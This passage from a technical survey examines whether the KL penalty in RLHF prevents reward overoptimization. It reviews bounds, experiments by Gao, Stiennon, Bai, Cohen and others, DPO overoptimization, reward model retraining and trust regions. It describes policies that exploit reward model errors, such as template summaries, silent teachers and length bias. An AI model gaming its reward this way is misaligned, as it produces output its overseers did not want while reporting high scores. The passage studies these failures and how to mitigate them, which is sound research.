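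Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the same divergence from a definition of a reasonable proxy. They require only that proxy and gold rewards have a positive correlation, ρ, under the reference policy. If we rescale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, the proxy equals ρ times the gold reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². Applying the chi-squared bound to the remainder gives

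gain in gold reward ≥ (1/ρ) · [ gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²(π‖π_ref)) ]

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy must have improved, and everything on that side except ρ can be estimated without the gold reward. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this definition.

In their RLHF experiment, the reference policy had a gold reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared, both more than 7 points higher than without a penalty. The difference of 0.13 between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs, which was 0.27, so this is weak evidence for preferring chi-squared.

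Laidlaw and colleagues found larger differences in tasks that take many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy could give doses close to the reference policy's at each step and still take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Training improved on the reference policy when the penalty measured differences in the situations the policy reached, using either KL or chi-squared, but not when it measured differences in each step's actions. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response, but they could differ for an agent that acts over many turns.

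The chi-squared bound can also greatly overstate the error. The chi-squared divergence is always at least exp(KL) − 1, so at 10 nats of KL, √χ² is at least 148. The bound then allows an average error of 148 standard deviations, while the sub-Gaussian bound allows about 4.5. If errors really are light-tailed, the chi-squared bound is far too loose at such distances, and the KL divergence describes the risk better.

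### The reference policy as an anchor

All these bounds start from the reward model's error under the reference policy, but researchers measure that error on the reward model's own data, which may not come from the reference policy.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to predict the tokens in the comparison data as well as to score responses. The reward model keeps the part of the language model that predicts the next token. They call a response unsupported if it contains a token to which this predictor gives effectively no probability.

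One study collected responses that a 7-billion-parameter model produced during RLHF and paired each with a response from the model before training. It then checked how often the proxy reward model agreed with a larger gold reward model about which response was better. They agreed 76% of the time on supported responses, close to the proxy's accuracy on test data, but only 58% of the time on unsupported responses, where guessing would give 50%.

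That gap supports the idea that reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar text, but it does not establish that unfamiliarity is the cause. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, and by then the policy had been selecting for high proxy scores, which favors overrated responses whether or not they are unfamiliar. Even at 76% accuracy, the proxy was wrong about nearly a quarter of the supported pairs, so a policy could find errors to exploit even among supported responses.

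Dai and colleagues' method, BSPO, assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. Policies trained with BSPO moved further from the reference without overoptimization than policies trained with a KL penalty. Dai and colleagues infer that the region of small KL divergence does not match the region where the reward model is accurate. The small-KL region excludes responses that resemble the reward model's training data but are unlikely under the reference, and it excludes unfamiliar responses only when it is restricted to policies very close to the reference. However, their gold standard was another reward model, whose judgments are more consistent than people's.

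Another problem is that the reference policy is trained to predict human text, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to such a predictor without staying close to the people it imitates. Training the predictor makes KL(people‖predictor) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy‖predictor) small, but together these do not limit KL(policy‖people). For example, suppose people never do something and the predictor gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A policy identical to the predictor then has zero KL divergence from the predictor but an infinite KL divergence from people.

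A careful predictor has reason to keep such probabilities above zero, because people might behave in some new way in a situation its data doesn't cover. Cohen and colleagues' idealized predictor gives more weight to new behaviors that are simpler to describe. If a rule such as "act normally until this event, then do X" takes 20 extra bits to describe, the predictor gives it at least about 2⁻²⁰ of the weight it gives to acting normally throughout. A policy can then follow the rule with a total KL divergence of about 14 nats, however long it goes on doing X. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar upper bound on the KL divergence needed for near-optimal reward in a new situation. The bound does not depend directly on how much data the predictor has been given. More data affects it only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

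The proof concerns a form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can carry out, so they tested part of the idea on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained a policy to write a teacher's side of a conversation, rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and limited its total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the policy learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies received a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence. With 10 nats, the policy moved toward the same behavior, but less successfully.

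A KL divergence of 10 nats corresponds to keeping one conversation in about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, and conclude that the policy was probably further from human text than from Mixtral. An automated judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the 10-nat policies 85% of the time. When the total KL divergence was 20 nats, the teacher was silent in a larger share of turns in longer conversations, even though the divergence per token was lower, so a small divergence per token does not rule out a large change in behavior.

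The experiment shows that a policy can produce repetitive, degenerate text while keeping a small KL divergence from the reference, and a reward model may never have scored such text during training. It does not show that a reward model trained on human comparisons would fail in the same way, because the experiment used a crude reward that nobody would want a policy to maximize. Cohen and colleagues would still use KL divergence, which rules out any response the reference would never give and which they show to be safer than limiting the total variation distance. But they would replace the reference with a cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the people it imitates, and asks for help with the remaining probability. A policy that stayed close to this imitator would be guaranteed to stay close to the people, but nobody yet knows how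 to build a practical version.

### The penalty as pessimism about the reward

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality also allows a more exact statement of what the penalty assumes about errors. For any policy,

E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = the minimum of E_π[r − ε] over all errors ε for which E_ref[exp(ε/β)] ≤ 1

The right-hand side is the lowest average gold reward possible under an assumption about the reward model's errors. Maximizing the penalized objective therefore means choosing the policy with the best worst case under that assumption. The assumption is that the reward model overrates a response with reference probability p by at most β · log(1/p). At β = 0.1 and p = 10⁻¹², the limit is 2.8 points, so an error of a million points is far larger than the penalty guards against.

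This makes the penalty a form of pessimism, but one that doesn't account for the reward model's training data. It allows the same error for two responses of equal reference probability, even if the reward model was trained on thousands of responses like one and none like the other.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose making the pessimism depend on the response. They replace the single score with a distribution of plausible scores, for example from several reward models trained separately, and imagine an adversary who can shift that distribution downward at a cost of β per nat. The worst case is

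−β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

where the average runs over the plausible scores for one response. If these are normally distributed with mean μ and variance v, the result is μ − v/(2β). Take two responses with a mean score of 2 and the same reference probability, and let β be 1. If the standard deviation of the scores is 0.2 for one response and 2 for the other, their effective rewards are 1.98 and 0. A KL penalty alone would treat them identically.

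The KL divergence here compares distributions of scores, not policies. Hahami and colleagues use one β for both this adversary and the reference penalty, but say the two coefficients need not be equal. When they are equal, lowering β lets the policy move further from the reference but also makes it more pessimistic about uncertain scores. The method also works only if the spread of scores reflects the real chance of error, but separately trained reward models can share mistakes.

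*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also changes the reward, because the reference penalty doesn't correct the proxy's mistakes. Its algorithm has no explicit KL penalty. It guards against regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy under the true reward. In the paper's tests, it reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO. A standard robust method, which prepares for the lowest plausible reward, peaked at only 0.79, so pessimism about the reward can do more harm than good.

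## Does the penalty reduce overoptimization in experiments?

Several groups have found that quality falls when a policy moves too far from the reference, as the distribution-shift argument claims. The evidence is weaker for the argument's other claim, that the penalty protects against this, because in the best-known experiment the penalty did no more for quality than stopping training earlier.

### Summaries judged by people

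Stiennon and colleagues ran one of the earliest tests, and it remains valuable because people judged the results. They trained summarization policies with different values of β against one reward model, an earlier version of the one behind their main results. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own.

Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, the reward model predicted that people would like the summaries even more, but their actual preference fell short of the prediction and then declined. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

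Policies trained against this reward model with β = 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended up 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the supervised model, so halving β multiplied the KL divergence by five. One far more heavily optimized policy reached 250 nats. Summaries are around 50 tokens long, so this is about 5 nats per token, and a typical token is about 150 times as likely under this policy as under the supervised model. Many of its summaries follow one template, in which somebody "stubbornly postponees" something, this is "negatively effecting" some part of life, and the summary closes with "pls halp". They still convey the rough gist of the post.

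The reward model had little basis for scoring such text, because its training comparisons came from human-written summaries, supervised models and lightly optimized policies that were at most 3.2 nats from their starting models. For the next reward model, Stiennon and colleagues added summaries from the policies at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. A policy trained against that model with β = 0.05 reached 18 nats, and people preferred its summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. A policy can therefore move 18 nats and still write good summaries, at least when the reward model has been trained on text from about that distance.

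The experiment shows that too small a β leads to overoptimization. It can't show whether the penalty does anything besides limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy, because the policies trained with larger values of β also moved least.

### Reward models trained on separate halves of the data

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked for overoptimization with a second reward model, which is cheaper than using human judgment. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained policies against the first model while scoring them with both. Real improvement should raise both scores, so a growing gap between them suggests that the policy is exploiting quirks of the first model.

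The experiment covered seven policy sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each policy was trained once against a 52-billion-parameter reward model and once against a reward model of its own size. In every case the two scores agreed closely at first and diverged later, with the second model giving the lower score. Training stayed robust for about 150,000 samples, and larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

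Bai and colleagues caution that these experiments are not conclusive, because the two reward models may fail in the same ways. Both learned from the same kind of data, and a shared error creates no gap between their scores, so the test can reveal overoptimization but can't rule it out. A policy may have begun to exploit shared errors well before the scores separated. The penalty had little effect on the result, since their coefficient was so small that they thought it might be unnecessary.

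In the same runs, the reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL for much of training, a pattern that later work relies on. Bai and colleagues explain it by supposing that training moves the policy a small distance δ. The KL divergence starts at zero and can't go below zero, so it has no term proportional to δ and grows as δ². The reward changes in proportion to δ itself, because the starting model has not been trained on the reward and there is no reason to expect it to be at a maximum. The gain in reward is therefore proportional to √KL, and moving from 1 nat to 4 gains as much as moving from 4 to 9. They also guessed that this line might be an upper limit on the reward at each KL divergence. The sub-Gaussian bound in the previous section is also an upper limit that grows with √KL.

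An earlier stage of the project showed why one limit on distance may not suit a whole policy. Bai and colleagues were training for helpfulness and harmlessness together, and many policies gave the same exaggerated answers to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. One such policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, but its helpfulness scores were still well within the range. They concluded that the policy was over-optimized for harmlessness and probably under-optimized for helpfulness. A larger β or an earlier stop would have eased the first problem but worsened the second. They partly corrected the imbalance by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

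### Curves for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with their gold reward model instead of human raters, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. Most of the policies had 1.2 billion parameters.

They optimized each proxy with PPO, setting β to zero except when testing the penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n sampling requires no training, and its KL divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which depends only on n.

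One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Gao and colleagues note that single prompts are erratic, but the pothole result is also a reminder that the gold score is only another reward model's output.

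Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward followed smooth curves. With d for √KL and the starting model's average reward set to zero, the formulas that fitted were

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is not the penalty coefficient.) They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then checked it at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), where it still held. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinite slope.

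For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks where the derivative is zero, at d = exp(a/b − 1). It falls back to its starting value when the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence at the peak. The curve is fairly flat near the top. By this formula, a policy at half the best KL divergence gets 95% of the best possible gain, and one at double gets 92%.

The peak's position is much more sensitive to reward model quality. In the reinforcement learning runs, a was about the same for every proxy size, and b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Because the peak's position depends exponentially on a/b, a small improvement in the reward model moves the peak a long way. The values in the table are illustrative, with a = 1 in both columns.

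| KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward if b = 0.333 | Gold reward if b = 0.286 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.95 | 2.12 |
| 50 | 2.46 | 3.12 |
| 150 | 2.02 | 3.48 |
| 400 | 0.03 | 2.88 |

Lowering b by 14% moves the peak from 55 nats to 148. Policy size seems to matter much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold rewards, though Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

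They expect the decline after the peak to come mainly from the reward model scoring text unlike its training data. If longer answers were better in the training comparisons, for instance, the reward model might learn to reward length and continue to do so after extra length has stopped helping. The curves are consistent with this distribution-shift explanation, but the experiment did not test it against others.

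KL divergence turned out to be a poor way to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to overoptimize until it fell. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior a lot and add little. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues found that human judges rated summaries from best-of-n and PPO about equally at the same average reward, although the PPO policy was further from the supervised model. A KL divergence of 10 nats can therefore correspond to choosing the best of 60,000 responses or to fairly mild training with PPO.

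### The coefficient sweep

To test the penalty, Gao and colleagues fixed the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each and trained with several values of β, including zero. If the penalty protects quality beyond limiting KL divergence, a penalized policy should have a higher gold reward than an unpenalized one at the same divergence.

The penalty did not reduce overoptimization in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Whatever the coefficient β, the gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. A larger β made the KL divergence and the gold reward level off earlier in training, but the curve of gold reward against KL divergence stayed the same. Gao and colleagues describe the effect as similar to early stopping. On this finding, a penalized run that settles at 30 nats and an unpenalized run stopped at 30 nats would have the same gold reward.

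At a given KL divergence, penalized policies in this experiment had a higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones but no higher gold reward, so all the extra proxy reward was error. The reason may be that the exact optimum of the penalized objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at that KL divergence. The penalty therefore favors changes that raise the proxy reward the most for the KL divergence they add, while training without it also makes changes that add KL divergence without raising the reward.

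At equal distance from the reference, the reward model overestimated the quality of penalized policies more than that of unpenalized ones. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. Distance from the reference still matters a great deal, because the gold reward falls when the policy moves too far away. But anything that limits the distance gives the same protection, and stopping training earlier also uses less compute.

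The penalty still has one practical advantage over early stopping, because a run with a large enough β levels off without anyone watching it. But someone has to choose β, just as they would have to choose a stopping point, and the proxy reward can't guide either choice because it continues to rise after the gold reward has peaked.

A large difference between penalized and unpenalized training, such as the one in Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, does not show that the penalty beats early stopping. An unpenalized run can pass through a good policy before reaching a bad one, so a fair comparison should use either the best point of each run or policies at equal KL divergence.

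There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the sweep. Gao and colleagues warn twice that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. It comes from one policy size, one proxy size and one set of prompts. The gold reward model belongs to the same GPT-3 family as the proxies, so it may share mistakes with them that human judges would have caught. The setup also leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what people want.

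The unpenalized runs were also restrained, because PPO's clipping limits movement away from a recent policy and so indirectly slows the growth of the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues say that this indirect effect appears to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty does, but that they do not know why. They presumably mean that the gap between proxy and gold rewards was smaller, since the gold rewards were equal at any given distance. One possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that clipping slows every kind of change, while the explicit penalty favors the changes that raise the proxy reward most per nat. If clipping does reduce overoptimization, the result of the sweep may not carry over to an algorithm without clipping or a similar constraint.

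### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in methods that have no separate reward model to exploit. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the formula for the reward-tilted reference to give the reward:

r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z

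The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses. DPO can then fit people's choices directly, using β times the log-ratio as the reward. β is part of the loss, and training needs no samples from the policy.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same quantity in different loss functions. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, with seven values of β for each combination of method and model size. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries beat the human-written ones, so this evidence also depends on evaluation by a model.

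The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. In the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with small values of β, it peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then declined. The smallest models moved furthest from the reference model and began to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO's loss penalizes reward gaps that are too large as well as those that are too small. IPO stayed closer to the reference model at the same β, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no overoptimization.

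Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But their formula for best-of-n, a quadratic in √KL, fitted about as well. The results confirm that quality rises and then falls as the KL divergence grows, but they don't favor either of Gao and colleagues' two formulas.

These results give limited support to the early-stopping account. A small β did not prevent the decline, but stopping after a quarter of the data would have. These methods can't be compared with an unpenalized run, because at β = 0 the loss no longer depends on the policy and so can't be used to train it.

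The cause of the decline may also differ. In ordinary RLHF, the policy finds responses that the reward model scores too highly. Here the loss constrains only the responses in the dataset, and the rest of the probability can go almost anywhere. Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference makes the first two equally likely, and the data contains two contradictory comparisons, one favoring the first response and one favoring the second. The loss is lowest when the policy makes those two equally likely, whether it gives them 50% each or gives them 1% each and puts 98% on the third response, which is not in the data. Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem with a single comparison and found that all three methods moved substantial probability onto responses outside the data. Since training never samples from the policy, it does not penalize that movement as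 the KL penalty in RLHF would.

They also found that a policy could stay close to the reference and still learn a crude feature such as response length. A response's length predicted its log-ratio between policy and reference better in smaller models and under tighter KL budgets. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features in the data. A policy can thus have a small KL divergence because it has learned little besides writing at a different length.

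### Changing the reward model

In Gao and colleagues' sweep, adjusting β only moved the policy along the same curve, while a better reward model changed the curve. Reward models can be improved during training.

The most direct way to reduce overoptimization is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Bai and colleagues tested this by training two 52-billion-parameter policies against reward models that had learned from datasets of equal size. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons, mostly between responses from early models. The other learned from an even mixture of those comparisons, comparisons of best-of-n responses, and comparisons of responses from policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers, not a synthetic gold reward, judged the policies, and they clearly preferred the one trained with the mixture.

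Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how much such updates could be worth. Suppose that training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model at each, that a and b stay the same, and that the distances add up. Each stage then contributes (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

The gain over a single stage is b · d · log k. At the distance where a single stage's reward peaks, that reward is b · d, so using two stages would raise it by a fraction of log 2, or 69%. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages become too short.

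Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to get a similar benefit without new labels. They observe that no reward model can reproduce human preferences exactly, so the best approximation depends on which responses it has to fit. Even with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses, a reward model fitted to them will generally not be the best one for the current policy's responses.

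To address this, they retrain the reward model on the original comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's output. For each of the two responses in a comparison, they divide its probability under the current policy by its probability under the starting policy, then multiply the two ratios to get the comparison's weight. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the comparison gets a weight of six. Retraining after every update would take too much computation, so they run many policy updates between retrainings.

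Ackermann and colleagues report that this correction significantly outperformed standard RLHF with PPO, DPO and two related methods, on both the Reddit summaries and a chatbot task. Their definition of standard RLHF already includes the KL penalty, so the correction provides a benefit that the penalty alone does not. BSPO and the Wasserstein method, described in the previous section, also got better results by changing the value assigned to a response during training.

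However, reweighting becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point. If both responses in a comparison have each gained 5 nats of log-probability, the comparison gets a weight of about 22,000, and a few like it can dominate the retraining. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 makes them less extreme but introduces bias. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight, and they keep the KL penalty in their objective.

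## Is the penalty a trust region?

According to the trust-region justification, the KL penalty prevents any single update from changing the policy too much. Such an update can make reinforcement learning fail even when the reward is perfect. A trust region does reduce this risk, but it limits distance from the recent policy, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF limits distance from the starting model.

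### Why a large update can backfire

Most RLHF algorithms evaluate an action by its advantage, which is the average reward when the policy takes that action and then continues as usual, minus the policy's average reward from the same state. Advantages are estimated from the old policy's samples, so they assume that the old policy also chooses the later actions. If an update changes the policy's behavior in several ways at once, these estimates can be badly wrong.

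Suppose a model answers a question in two steps. It first works out the answer or guesses, then checks the answer or skips the check. A correct answer gets a reward of 1. Working out the answer reduces the reward by 0.2, and so does checking it, because each makes the response longer. The answer is correct unless the model guesses and skips the check.

The old policy almost always works out the answer and checks it, which earns 0.6. Occasionally it guesses and then checks, or works out the answer without checking, and either one earns 0.8. Guessing therefore has an estimated advantage of 0.2, and so does skipping the check. Adding both advantages to 0.6 gives an estimated reward of 1 for a policy that always guesses and never checks, but that policy would actually earn 0.

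| How often the new policy guesses, and how often it skips the check | Reward predicted from the old policy's samples | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If p is how often the new policy does each, the predicted reward is 0.6 + 0.4p and the actual reward is 0.6 + 0.4p − p². The predicted gain grows in proportion to p, but the error grows as p², so a small enough step in this direction raises the actual reward and a large one lowers it. The rewards are correct throughout, so reward model error doesn't cause the drop.

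An algorithm can avoid this kind of error by treating the whole response as one action, so that there are no later steps to misjudge. It can then estimate the new policy's reward from old samples, weighting each one by its new probability divided by its old probability. With unlimited samples this would be exact, but real batches are small. Suppose an update raises the probability of one response from 0.0001 to 0.5. A batch of 1,000 old samples has only about a 10% chance of containing that response, so the estimate usually leaves out a response that the new policy gives half the time. If the response does appear once, it gets a weight of 5,000 and counts for ten times as much as it should.

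### The TRPO bound

TRPO turns the idea of a small enough step into a guarantee. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an exact formula for the reward of a new policy:

η(π_new) = η(π_old) + Σ_s ρ_new(s) · Σ_a π_new(a|s) · A_old(s, a)

Here η is the expected total reward, s is a situation, a is an action and A_old is the advantage under the old policy. For a language model, s would be the prompt and the tokens written so far. The weight ρ_new(s) measures how often the new policy reaches s, with each later step discounted by a factor γ below 1.

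Measuring ρ_new requires running the new policy. TRPO replaces it with ρ_old, which can be estimated from the existing samples, and calls the result L(π_new). The predicted rewards in the table above are values of L. They are too high because L is calculated as if the model had still worked out its answer when it decides whether to check.

The guarantee is

η(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C · max_s KL(π_old(·|s)‖π_new(·|s)), with C = 4γ · A_max / (1 − γ)²

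where A_max is the largest advantage in absolute value. The proof uses the fact that two policies that differ by at most α in total variation can run side by side and choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α at each step. The approximation goes wrong only in situations that the policies reach after choosing differently, and the chance of this is roughly proportional to α. Even there, the error is limited by how differently the new policy acts, which is again proportional to α. The total error is therefore proportional to α², and α² is never larger than the KL divergence.

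When the new policy equals the old one, the right-hand side equals the old policy's reward. Maximizing it therefore can't give a policy worse than the old one, provided the advantages are exact.

The constant makes the guarantee very conservative. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, C is 39,600 times A_max. The gain in L is also limited by how far the policy moves, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if the KL divergence stays below about 0.000013 nats in every situation. Schulman and colleagues note that this penalty would make the steps very small, so they instead cap the KL divergence at a chosen value δ. They cap its average over situations because limiting it in every situation is impractical. In their experiments, capping the average worked about as well as capping the maximum. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved that, with the average capped at δ, an update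 can make the policy worse by only a limited amount that depends on δ.

TRPO puts the old policy first in the KL divergence, while the RLHF penalty puts the policy in training first, but this is not the important difference between them. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies the bound to training with verifiable rewards, points out that the guarantee holds in either direction because both KL divergences limit the same total variation distance. Its method limits KL(π‖π_old), in the same order as the RLHF penalty, and is still a trust region because π_old is the policy from the previous update.

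### Clipping and the adaptive coefficient

PPO aims for TRPO's reliability with ordinary gradient steps. Let w be an action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the batch. PPO maximizes the average of

min( w · A, clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

where the clip function replaces any w outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer end of the range. If a token did better than expected, PPO gains from making it more probable until it is 20% more probable than before, and then gains nothing more. For a token that did worse than expected, the incentive to make it less probable stops at 20% below. The minimum matters when an earlier step has moved a token the wrong way, since the objective then still rewards moving it back.

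Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than 20%, but it doesn't prevent larger changes, because all tokens share the same network and gradient steps for some can push others past that limit. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) observes that the clipped objective therefore defines no formal trust region, unlike a KL penalty toward the recent policy, although a different theory still guarantees steady improvement. However, Colletti and Holzinger (2026) show in *KLip-PPO* that a KL penalty between successive policies reproduces the clipped gradient exactly if its coefficient varies from sample to sample, with a jump at the edge of the clipping range. On five simulated control tasks, the two versions produced indistinguishable training curves.

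The PPO paper also tested an explicit penalty on KL divergence from the recent policy. Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose one coefficient for this penalty, because the right value differs between problems and changes during training. They therefore set a target KL divergence for each update. After the update, they halved the coefficient if the KL divergence was less than the target divided by 1.5, and doubled it if the divergence was more than 1.5 times the target. With a target of 0.01 nats, these thresholds are about 0.0067 and 0.015. The coefficient's initial value hardly matters, because it adjusts quickly.

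"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared these methods on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs per task, and scaled the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Having a limit on the updates mattered much more than which limit was used. With no limit, the average score was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy much worse than random. Clipping at 20% scored 0.82, the best adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72.

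Ziegler and colleagues later used a controller similar to PPO's for the reference penalty in RLHF, which may have encouraged people to treat the two penalties as the same. But their controller regulates the policy's total distance from the starting model, while PPO's regulates how far the policy moves in the latest update.

### Speed and destination

Under a trust region, a hundred steps of 0.01 nats in the same direction can take a policy about 100 nats from the start, not 1, because the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved. The policy stops moving only when no nearby policy has a higher reward. A trust region therefore affects how fast training proceeds and perhaps which local optimum it finds, whereas the reference penalty changes the optimum itself.

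We can see the difference between the two penalties by replacing the reference policy with the current policy and then continuing training. This is called a reference reset, and it turns one penalty into the other.

Suppose training reaches the exact optimum before each reset. After the first round, the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). That policy becomes the reference for the second round, whose optimum multiplies it by exp(r/β) again:

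π_ref · exp(r/β) · exp(r/β) = π_ref · exp(2r/β)

After k rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(k · r/β), which is the optimum of a single round with coefficient β/k.

In the three-response example, one round at β = 1 gives the overrated response C a probability of 3.5%. If we reset the reference to the trained policy and train again at β = 1, the same tilt applies again and gives exactly the optimum of a single round at β = 0.5, with C at 51%. A third round would raise C to 96%.

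The second round moves the policy only 1.08 nats from its new reference but leaves it 3.03 nats from the original one. Someone watching only the current penalty would see a modest divergence and an unchanged coefficient while the policy became worse than the untrained model. With a fixed reference, β = 1 would have kept C at 3.5% however long training continued.

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* penalizes both distances at once, which lets us separate their effects. The method has one overall coefficient β. A share α of it applies to the KL divergence from the starting model and the rest to the KL divergence from the recent policy π_t. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* proves that the two penalties together equal a single penalty toward a mixture of the two policies, so that the optimum of each round is

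π_{t+1} ∝ π_ref^α · π_t^(1−α) · exp(r/β)

Repeated rounds lead to the policy π found by setting π_{t+1} = π_t = π and solving, which gives π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/(αβ)). This is the reward-tilted reference with coefficient αβ, the part of the coefficient that applies to the starting model. The part that applies to the recent policy does not appear in the formula.

The share of the coefficient on the starting model, α, affects how many rounds training needs. In the three-response example with β = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of C rises to 3.5%, 17% and 31% in successive rounds, approaching 51%. If α = 1, training reaches the optimum for β in one round. If α = 0, each round resets the reference to the current policy, and the policy keeps moving toward the highest-scoring response.

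### Resets in practice

In real training, resets have an effect that the formula does not predict. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies trained to summarize Reddit posts against a learned reward model, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. One policy had β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 gradient steps, and the other had β = 0.06 and no resets. Five rounds at 0.3 have the same optimum as one round at 0.06, so the two policies should become alike.

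The policies' proxy rewards became similar, but the policy trained with resets had a significantly higher gold reward. Lowering β further did not close the gap. Another variant kept the original reference and divided β by the round number, so that each round had the same optimum as the corresponding round with resets. This did better than a fixed β but still worse than resets.

Two policies that had both reached the same optimum would have equal gold rewards, so the difference must come from incomplete training, where the gold reward depends on the path of optimization as well as the optimum.

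Ackermann and colleagues explain it by the flatness of the solutions that training finds. A solution is flat if small changes to the network's parameters barely lower the reward. They argue that errors in a reward model are often narrow peaks, where two similar responses get very different scores, since true quality is unlikely to change so suddenly. A policy in a flat region would then depend less on such errors.

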